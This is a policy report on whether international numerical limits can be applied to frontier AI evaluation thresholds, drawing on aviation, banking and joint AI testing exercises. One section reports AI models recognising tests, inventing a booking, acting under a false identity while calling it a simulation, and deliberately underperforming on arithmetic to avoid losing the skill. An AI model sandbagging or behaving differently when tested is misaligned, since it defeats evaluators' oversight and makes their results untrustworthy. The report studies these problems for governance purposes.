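American law required cockpit voice recorders to keep only two hours of sound, after which they recorded over the oldest part. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule by the US aviation regulator, describes recordings that were lost this way. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to about 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline realised how serious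 the incident was, the recorder had erased the crew's conversation. American accident investigators listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a recorder had overwritten the relevant sound, and by January 2024 they had counted at least 14 more.

The EU put the 25-hour rule into law in 2015, before ICAO adopted its standard. The FAA did not propose one until December 2023. Congress then passed a law in May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet whose recorder also overwrote the evidence. The law covered new airliners from May 2025, more than four years after ICAO's date, and the FAA's own rule followed in February 2026. Cost did not justify the delay, since the FAA estimates that a longer recorder adds at most $5,209 per aircraft and that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented five deaths in 20 years. Other countries are late too. A working paper for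 ICAO's Assembly calls for the organisation to examine why countries around the world struggle to meet the start dates of some standards.

The American rule now goes further than ICAO's because it also covers many lighter aircraft, so the FAA intends to notify ICAO of the difference. A long list of differences therefore doesn't prove that a country's regulation is lax. Many of the differences in the FAA's *Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* are also trivial, such as a speed of 22 knots where ICAO has 20.

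States have a practical reason to stay close to ICAO's standards, because falling below the minimum puts their airlines' foreign routes at risk. Article 33 of the convention requires states to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. The FAA can also stop foreign airlines from adding American routes if it judges that their home country supervises them poorly, and the EU publishes a list of airlines it bans.

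ICAO has audited its members since 1999. Auditors ask up to 790 questions about a country's laws, inspectors and enforcement, and the country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. The average score for 159 states rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A paper by ICAO (2025) for its Assembly gives a slightly lower average, 67.7 percent, for the end of 2024. The average for 2025 was 69 percent, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities*.

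These scores measure how well a government supervises aviation, not how many aircraft meet a given standard. Scores are lowest for investigating accidents (56 percent) and resolving identified safety problems (57 percent). At the end of 2024, ICAO had nine unresolved "significant safety concerns" about six countries, including Russia and Ecuador. Some governments also delay scrutiny. Between 2022 and 2024, ten safety audits or related activities were postponed at a state's request.

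Disclosure of national differences from ICAO standards has improved but remains patchy. According to a summary on GlobalSpec of ICAO's manual on differences, more than 70 percent of states once had no effective system for reporting them. More than 60 percent of audited states now have one, but 80 percent still have trouble publishing their significant differences in the official guide that pilots use. A foreign pilot may therefore not learn about a difference from that guide.

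It is hard to tell how much the audits have helped. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the audits began, with four in 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. Among countries with repeat audits, 50 scores went up and 39 went down, for an average gain of about five points. This is consistent with audits encouraging improvement, though part of the gain may come from governments that were already improving.

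### The 8 percent capital ratio

The members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. The committee is not based on a treaty, and its standards have no legal force until members write them into their own rules. Its best-known limit, which dates from 1988, requires banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do.

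The weights reflect how likely different assets are to lose value. Suppose a bank had $100 million each in company loans, mortgages and rich countries' government bonds. The simple 1988 weights counted the loans in full, the mortgages at half and the bonds at zero, so the bank's risk-weighted assets were $150 million and it needed $12 million of capital.

The minimum capital ratio for banks stayed at 8 percent, but the amount of capital it required varied a great deal. In 2004 the Basel Committee allowed large banks to estimate risks with their own models, subject to approval by their supervisors. If the standard calculation valued a bank's assets at $150 million for this purpose and the bank's model valued them at $60 million, the bank would need only $4.8 million of capital. When the committee gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical loans to assess in 2013, their estimates differed enough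 to move a bank's ratio from 10 percent to as much as 12 or as little as 8. In 2017 the committee limited the benefit of models by setting a floor at 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. The bank in the example would then have to count at least $108.75 million of assets and hold at least $8.7 million of capital.

Countries joined the 1988 accord for several reasons. Developing countries' failure to repay their debts had weakened large American banks, and Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks complained that this would favour Japanese competitors, which held less. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common approach, which banks from other countries might have had to meet in New York and London. The wider accord followed the next year. Many countries outside the committee later adopted the accord's capital ratio, perhaps because foreign supervisors and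 lenders expected it. It is still uncertain how much countries acted from fear of exclusion and how much from concern about bank failures.

The Basel Committee checks its members through peer reviews, which compare each jurisdiction's rules with the agreed minimum. The reviews have used four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant (Basel Committee, 2025). In October 2025 the committee discussed how to make the order of the grades clearer, since "materially non-compliant" is easy to mistake for the worst grade.

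The EU received that grade in 2014. Reviewers concluded that its banks might not hold enough capital for a future crisis, according to GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*. An earlier review of the draft rules had already criticized how the EU defined capital and let banks rate their own risks, GlobalCapital reported in *Europe’s bank capital definitions, risk-weight cherry-picking come under fire from Basel*. The EU had time to fix its rules but still got a poor grade, and the committee could not fine it or force it to change them.

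Members have also delayed the 2017 reforms. They were due in January 2022, but the committee postponed them by a year during the pandemic. The EU applied most of them only in January 2025 and postponed the part on trading risks until 2027. Britain set 2027 as the start date for nearly all of them. In the United States, regulators proposed strict rules in July 2023, and banks campaigned against them. In September 2024, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision announced a plan to halve the proposed increase in capital for the largest banks. The United States still had no final rule at the end of 2025.

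Peer review is even slower than adopting the rules. In December 2025 the Basel Committee completed its reviews of two other standards, for stable funding and large exposures, and graded Britain largely compliant on both. It had only just started to review the 2017 reforms of risk weights. Even with the law passed, EU banks still have trouble with data quality and with interpreting the new requirements, according to *EBA report on supervisory convergence* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

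Meeting the ratio doesn't guarantee that a bank is safe. At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse's capital, by the strictest definition, was 14.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Customers withdrew their money anyway, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS less than three months later. An AI model could likewise stay below a threshold for help with viruses and still be dangerous in a way the test doesn't measure.

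### What the successful limits share

| Limit | Test | Why states apply it | How others check | Main departures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex: 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle | Laboratory analysis of meat | WTO food rules and trade pressure | Importers test shipments | The EU and China ban the drug |
| 1958 Agreement: head-injury score of 1,000 | Crash with dummies | One approval opens many markets | Countries report faulty cars and may ban sales | The United States uses a different test and limit |
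| ICAO: 25 hours of cockpit sound | Capacity of the recorder | Access to foreign routes | ICAO audits; American and EU checks | The United States was over four years late; oversight scores average 69 percent |
| Basel: capital of 8 percent | Capital divided by risk-weighted assets | Access to foreign markets and lenders' trust | Peer reviews of national rules | The EU was "materially non-compliant"; several members delayed reforms |

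Where these limits spread successfully, countries generally had an agreed test, experience of harm, a regulator at home, and some cost to outsiders.

An agreed test matters most where one country has to trust another's result, as under the 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations. The Basel capital ratio spread even though banks measured their risks differently. But agreeing on a test isn't enough to make a limit spread, as the dispute over ractopamine shows.

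Car crashes, air accidents and bank failures had done visible damage before governments agreed on limits. Ractopamine had no comparable record of harm to people who ate the meat, and Codex members split almost evenly over its limit. But harm alone doesn't determine where a limit should be set, and any rule can take years to follow, as the list of overwritten recordings shows. Frontier AI has had incidents, but no disaster from which a committee could work out whether to set a virology threshold at 30 correct answers or 60.

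National regulators enforce a numerical limit through inspections and penalties. ICAO's scores suggest that many governments still do this badly, eight decades after the Chicago Convention. Enforcement may be easier for frontier AI, because almost every country has airlines or airports to supervise but few have leading AI developers. Capable regulators in those few countries would cover most frontier models.

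The best explanation for the failures is that the countries that stayed out lost little by doing so. The EU had laboratories and food regulators when it rejected the ractopamine limit, and the United States had crash tests and a car safety agency when it stayed out of the 1958 Agreement. Both also had home markets large enough to let them stand apart. Smaller countries with airlines or banks that operate abroad have less choice. A frontier AI standard would need a comparable penalty for staying out, such as losing access to customers in the countries that apply it. That penalty would matter least to a country with a huge market of its own.

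Four famous cases cannot prove that these features caused the limits to spread. Proposed limits that never got past a committee are less well documented, and some of them may have had good tests and willing regulators too. Governments also accept a limit more easily when their industry can meet it cheaply. By the time the United States required 25-hour recorders, some cost almost the same as two-hour recorders.

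## Whether an evaluation threshold gives the same result everywhere

The fourth condition is that laboratories in Tokyo and Paris should reach the same verdict when they apply the same threshold to the same model. Crash tests come close to meeting this condition because the UN regulation fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummies. AI laboratories can use the same questions and still get very different scores. How far their results can differ depends partly on the kind of threshold they share.

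### Compute, capability and risk

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. An evaluation threshold, like the invented one of 40 correct answers out of 100, ties a capability threshold to a particular test. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely and severe the harm from a model may be. People use these terms in different ways, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the Paris summit in February 2025.

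Every threshold also needs a *trigger*, a rule on who must do what, and by when, once a model reaches it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model reaches the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the duties for models with systemic risk then apply. Two countries could agree on the virology threshold but attach different duties to it, for instance if one required filters and the other only a report.

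| Threshold | What someone has to find out | Example | Why two countries might get different results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | How many operations the training took | The EU's 10²⁵ operations | They count different parts of the training |
| Capability | What the model can do under stated conditions | 40 of 100 virology questions | They test under different conditions |
| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | At most one death in a million per year | They make different assumptions about attackers and defences |

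### A threshold that is easy to copy

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that the model learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

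6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The result is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of California's 10²⁶. In the EU, the duties for models with systemic risk would apply unless the developer persuaded the Commission that the model was an exception. The model would not count as a frontier model under California's SB 53. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a real model between the two thresholds, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024).

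Legislators can copy a compute threshold easily because it needs no test. The developer can do the calculation before training starts, and officials in Tokyo and Paris who have the same figures will get the same answer. They may still disagree about what to count. For example, the EU includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. A country that counted only the main training run would get a lower figure, though this matters only for models near the threshold.

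Compute is a poor measure of danger, however, because it doesn't show what a model can do. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. A developer can make a small model more capable by training it on a stronger model's answers, and users can improve a finished model's abilities by giving it tools or more time to reason. Compute works better as a first filter for deciding which models need testing. CFG's proposal for interim thresholds took a similar approach, combining compute with abilities such as helping to synthesise biological agents or self-replicating.

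### What a capability test has to fix

Many capability thresholds are too vague to give a single result. Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies such as ISO and IEC draw up a common list of "precursory" capabilities, the component skills a model needs before it can do serious damage. The paper also quotes a criterion from British government guidance, that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has reached the threshold.

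To meet that criterion, a standard first has to specify the tasks, including their exact wording. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AI models tried to solve cybersecurity puzzles. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that corrected the name would have rated the model as more capable.

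The model's tools also affect the result. When the testers removed either the command line or the Python tool, scores fell only slightly, because the models usually found a way to reach the missing tool through the remaining one. But this took far more tokens, 13 times as many in one case. Under a tight token limit, removing a tool could have made the models fail.

The number of attempts can matter more than either. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 30 percent. If it gets five attempts and needs only one success, its chance of solving each task is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. The model would be well below a 50 percent threshold under the first rule and well above it under the second. Real models are often inconsistent in this way. Seah and colleagues found that, in one set of 79 puzzles, the two models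 solved 39 and 45 puzzles in some attempts but not in others.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into *elicitation*, or drawing out a model's abilities. They can reword the instructions, add worked examples or let the model reason for longer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the EU. It recommends scoring every model's output in the same way but notes that different models may need different prompts, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. Instead of fixing the prompts, a standard could fix the effort, say at 200 hours of expert time, but a skilled team would get more out of those hours than an unskilled one.

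Elicitation also uses up test questions. Testers can inflate the final score if they adjust their prompts using the same questions that produce it. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final score. A test with 100 virology questions would then have only 20 to 30 left for the score that determines whether the developer must install filters.

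Multiple-choice questions are simple to score, but longer answers and sequences of actions need a judge, and many laboratories use another AI model for this. In the part of the joint exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, on an earlier exercise, reports that human reviewers also differed in how they interpreted answers, even within one language and despite detailed guides.

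Several technical settings can also shift the score. The same model may perform worse on one cloud provider's computers than on another's, for example because a provider has compressed it to save money. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on the 79 puzzles, one model's average score fell by 39 percent, while the other model's changed much less. Testers also choose whether to switch off the model's safeguards. With safeguards on, a refusal to answer a virology question is scored the same as not knowing the answer.

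### One model on both sides of the line

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by placing a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out. According to ARC Prize, the test's publisher, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026 on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). If a law required extra safeguards for models that score 80 percent or more, Astra would need them under the adapted set-up but not the standard one.

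The set-up can also change which company the law affects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A 75 percent threshold on that set-up would cover Fable but not Astra.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a determined user could get from Astra. For dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because an attacker will not stick to the standard set-up.

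The test also became outdated quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that, at launch, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent. A 50 percent threshold would have covered no model in March and both leading ones by November. Those eight months are shorter than the 38 weeks that ISO and IEC normally allow for replies alone.

### Chance and the number of tasks

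Two laboratories with identical set-ups can still disagree by chance. A test uses a sample of the possible tasks, and another equally good sample would give a slightly different score. Scores typically differ from the model's true success rate by √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is that rate and n is the number of tasks. About 95 percent of scores fall within twice that distance of the true rate.

Suppose the line is 50 percent and the model's true success rate is exactly 50 percent.

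| Number of tasks | Typical error | Range of 95 percent of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | √(0.25 / 100) = 5 points | 40 to 60 percent |
| 1,000 | √(0.25 / 1,000) = 1.6 points | 47 to 53 percent |

Using ten times as many tasks reduces the error only by about a factor of three, but this helps a great deal when a model is slightly above the threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent and the model's true rate is 55 percent, a test with 100 tasks will put it below the threshold about 13 percent of the time, and two laboratories with separate samples of tasks will disagree in almost a quarter of cases. With 1,000 tasks, they will hardly ever disagree. But if the true rate is exactly 50 percent, they will disagree about half the time however many tasks they use.

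These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If 20 questions all concern the same laboratory technique, a model that knows the technique will tend to get them all right, so the real error is larger. The comparison point can also be uncertain, since a different group of specialists might have averaged 36 on the virology test instead of 40.

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends publishing the range of true rates compatible with a score, not just the score. It calculates that a score of 83 on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 74 to 89 percent. A standard would also have to specify which part of the range counts. If a model had to have safeguards whenever the top of its range reached 50 percent, a score of 41 percent would be enough on a test with 100 tasks, but 47 percent would be needed on one with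 1,000. A developer whose model scored 44 percent would then have a good reason to pay for a longer test. If only the bottom of the range counted, developers would benefit from short, imprecise tests.

### What happened when institutes tested the same models

AI safety institutes have run several joint exercises to see how closely their results agree. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1. They began with school mathematics problems. Their results differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three used the same general prompting method. After sharing code and reading one another's logs, they traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model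 write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts. Britain and Singapore gave Llama basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5. The Americans spent longer on their prompts, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. Llama would have exceeded a threshold of 80 only in the American test. The British and American teams reported error ranges of less than half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap between their scores.

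The mathematics result is encouraging because the differences almost disappeared once the teams worked together. But this happened because engineers compared code, which a written standard would not have made them do. Both tests were also simple, with short answers and no tools.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder comparison. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three models as office assistants in 12 scenarios, six from each institute. In one, the assistant had to send a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its own side was considering a lawsuit. The institutes used the same models, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own testing software and simulated office. They ran each scenario ten times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did the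 whole task correctly and made no mistakes with sensitive data.

| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run in Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run in Korea | Korea's scenarios, run in Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run in Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other, which is good agreement for such complicated tests. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, which would pass a 50 percent threshold in Singapore and fail it in Korea. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 100 comparisons with 60 runs on each side. Differences between the two versions included how the assistant communicated with the simulated user and when the software cut off long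 runs, but the institutes did not establish which difference caused the gap.

Model B handled the data without mistakes in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so almost all of the gap came from how often it completed the task correctly. That is worrying for capability thresholds, because tests for dangerous abilities also measure whether a model can complete a task.

Results can also vary with language. In the exercise by Seah and colleagues, human graders judged one model's behaviour safe in 57 percent of tasks in English and 47 percent in Farsi. But with 156 tasks per language and a single run, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the gap may be partly due to chance. A country that translated a test would still need to check that the translation was as hard as the original.

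NAAIMES draws on this experience, but its guidance leaves out the kinds of test a frontier threshold would probably depend on most: tests of agents that carry out long tasks with tools, attempts to break through safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

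### Models that behave differently in tests

AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test. In one of the Korean scenarios, an assistant had to book a flight on a simulated website. When the booking page did not open, the assistant wrote that this was a demo or test environment, invented a reservation and entered the flights in the calendar. Baek and colleagues found explicit remarks of this kind only in this scenario. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in their English tasks, including one in which a model applied for a social security number under a false identity and described all of it as a simulation.

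A model might also underperform on purpose. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 percent of arithmetic questions correctly when a document gave it a reason to do well. It answered only 34 percent correctly when the document said that the developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50 percent. The situation was artificial and the model is now old, but the experiment closely resembles an evaluation threshold, where a high score has consequences for the model.

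NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this silent awareness. This makes results harder to reproduce, because one laboratory's simulation may be more convincing than another's. Singapore and Korea tried to hide file paths and web addresses that could reveal the test, but a standard could not easily specify how realistic a simulated office has to be.

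### Questions that nobody can publish

Another problem is that the questions and model answers in tests of whether a model can help with weapons could themselves help an attacker. ISED advises evaluators to keep this material secret and publish how they created and checked it, perhaps with harmless examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see more. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, likewise proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests.

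Secrecy makes it hard for a second country to check the result. Governments could give the same secret questions to every national laboratory, but each additional copy increases the risk of a leak, and some governments would not trust one another with them. China, for example, does not belong to the network of institutes. Alternatively, each country could write its own questions of equal difficulty, and two laboratories could check the difficulty by giving both sets to the same ten models. If the models scored six points lower on average on the Paris questions than on the Tokyo questions, Paris could lower its threshold by six points. Examination boards make similar adjustments between one year's papers and the next. But the adjustment might not hold for a new model with different training, so laboratories would have to repeat the comparison regularly.

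Third, one trusted laboratory could do the testing and other countries could accept its findings, as they do with approvals under the UN's vehicle rules. This would guarantee a single result, but those countries would also accept any mistakes the laboratory made.

### How much harm is acceptable

Two governments may disagree about how dangerous a model is even if two laboratories agree exactly on what it can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. Established safety-critical industries set thresholds for the risk itself. In the United States, for example, aircraft failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year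 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The same threshold can give different results in two countries because applying it may require an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which testing the model can't supply. Suppose two countries forbid any model that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic. Both use the same tests, which suggest that a particular model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. One country's intelligence service believes that 20 people a year would try, so the added risk is 20 × 2/10,000, or 0.4 percentage points, and the model is illegal there. The other country's service believes that only two would try, which gives 0.04 percentage points and makes the model legal.

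The comparison point can have the same effect. Many developers assess *marginal risk*, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. A new model may look dangerous to a country that compares it with an internet search, but harmless to one that compares it with the best model already on sale. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed when the comparison point keeps moving. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight models.

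Better data could narrow these disagreements but not settle whether the limit should be 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. That depends on how much people value the model's benefits, how they weigh a small chance of a catastrophe against frequent smaller harms, and who bears the risk. A country that hosts a leading developer receives taxes and jobs from it, while an epidemic could start in any country. Participants in the Paris meeting acknowledged that thresholds involve such value judgements, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that expressing a threshold as a precise probability can hide them.

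### Sharing the test but not the threshold

One answer is to standardise only the evaluation method and let each state set its own threshold. The EU and California already do something like this with compute, since both count operations but set different thresholds. Standards bodies also have more experience with methods than with thresholds, and one of SC 42's projects, ISO/IEC 42119-8, concerns the assessment of systems that generate text.

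This would be better than separate national tests. A developer could test a model once and compare the score with every country's threshold. Governments could also tell immediately which country was stricter if their thresholds were 30 and 40 on the same virology test, unlike with the American and UN limits for head injuries. And negotiators could agree on a test without first agreeing on how much harm is acceptable.

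The test method can't be fully separated from the threshold, though. Allowing five attempts instead of one can affect the result more than moving the threshold from 40 to 60 percent, so a country or company that wanted a weaker requirement could argue for fewer attempts, less elicitation or tighter token limits. These choices attract less attention than a change in the threshold because they look technical. Governments might also want thresholds too far apart for one test to measure. A test that distinguishes well between models that score around 40 percent may have too few hard questions to distinguish between models that score around 90 percent.

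Laboratories would probably need a practical check as well as a written method. Before testing a new model, each laboratory could test an open model whose score the others had already established. A laboratory whose score was five points off would look for the fault before its results counted. The institutes in effect did this with Llama and the mathematics problems, and it worked. The evidence for agents is weaker, since Singapore's and Korea's results agreed closely in five comparisons but were 23 points apart in the sixth. Until laboratories can explain such gaps, it would be safer for a law to treat a score near the threshold as a reason for further tests than as proof that the model is safe.

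A shared method would also not by itself make a country act on the results. A government could adopt the whole test, set its threshold at 100 percent or set none, and still be following the international standard.

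## What AI standards and developers' safety frameworks now require

The published ISO and IEC standards on AI risk contain no evaluation threshold that could spread from country to country. Under them, an organisation sets its own limits and keeps records of how it applies them. The EU's code of practice and developers' safety frameworks cover frontier models in much more detail, including which dangers to test for and which abilities call for safeguards. But the developer still sets the threshold and judges whether its model has reached it, and no single test score is enough to decide this.

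### ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, is a guide to managing risk in any organisation. The organisation first chooses its *risk criteria*, which it uses to judge how serious a risk is. It then identifies risks, analyses them, compares the results with the criteria and deals with the risks that are too high. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the same steps to AI. Both give recommendations rather than requirements, so they are not meant for certification.

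ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives, so a developer could follow it while treating an AI-assisted epidemic mainly as a threat to its reputation. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for this reason and note that ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task.

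ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its AI risks and its systems' effects on people and society, choose ways to treat the risks, audit itself and have top management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data comes from, and the company must give reasons for leaving any out. Independent auditors can certify that a company has met these requirements.

Suppose a developer that wants certification tests its model on the 100 invented virology questions. It could set the threshold for requiring filters at 40 correct answers or at 95. The auditor would object if the developer had no criterion or ignored the one it had, but the standard gives the auditor little basis for calling 95 too high. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and has revised its thresholds several times since.

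JTC 21's draft on risk management supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the draft must focus on those rather than on risks to a company's reputation. Providers must also test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. The metrics and thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act sets no numbers, and the testing duty doesn't cover general-purpose models.

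### The safety chapter of the EU code

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models count as posing systemic risk. It contains ten commitments and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

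For each of the four, the provider defines *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so the provider has to decide in advance which further abilities would be a concern. It must also explain how it will judge, with a safety margin, whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, and it may not release the model if the risk is too high.

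The code requires providers to put as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

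Some of the code reads like a management-system standard. Commitment 8, for example, requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) draws on other safety-critical industries to interpret these duties and adds a detailed checklist. An ISO committee could adopt this part of the code with few changes because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

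### What three developers have written

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Most are American and none is Chinese. The others include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A second threshold covers new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

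OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and California's SB 53, sets three tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help with known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests a later baseline for its threshold on new weapons, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The earlier date makes a threshold stricter because help that a 2023 chatbot could already give still counts as added help.

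Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which a model is supposed to reach before it gets to a critical level of ability. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. It may then add safeguards, or move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from that level. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

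OpenAI uses scores fixed in advance as warning signs, but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. None of the three has a binding rule as simple as 40 correct answers out of 100.

| | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code | The three developers |
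| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to assess | Those the organisation identifies | The same, plus effects on people and society | Four named risks, and others the provider finds | Named risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks |
| Thresholds | Organisation should choose criteria | Organisation must choose criteria | Provider must define measurable tiers | Levels of ability described in words |
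| Testing | Method left open | Method left open | State-of-the-art tests with realistic effort | Test results plus expert judgement |
| Safeguards | Choose and justify them | Choose them and compare with 38 controls | Enough to make the risk acceptable | Filters, monitoring and protection against theft |
| Outside review | None required | Optional certification | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Required at Anthropic in some cases, otherwise mostly optional |
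| Incident reports | No specific duty | A plan for informing users | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Internal procedures and whatever the law requires |
| Who sets the threshold | The organisation | The organisation | The provider, supervised by the AI Office | The company |

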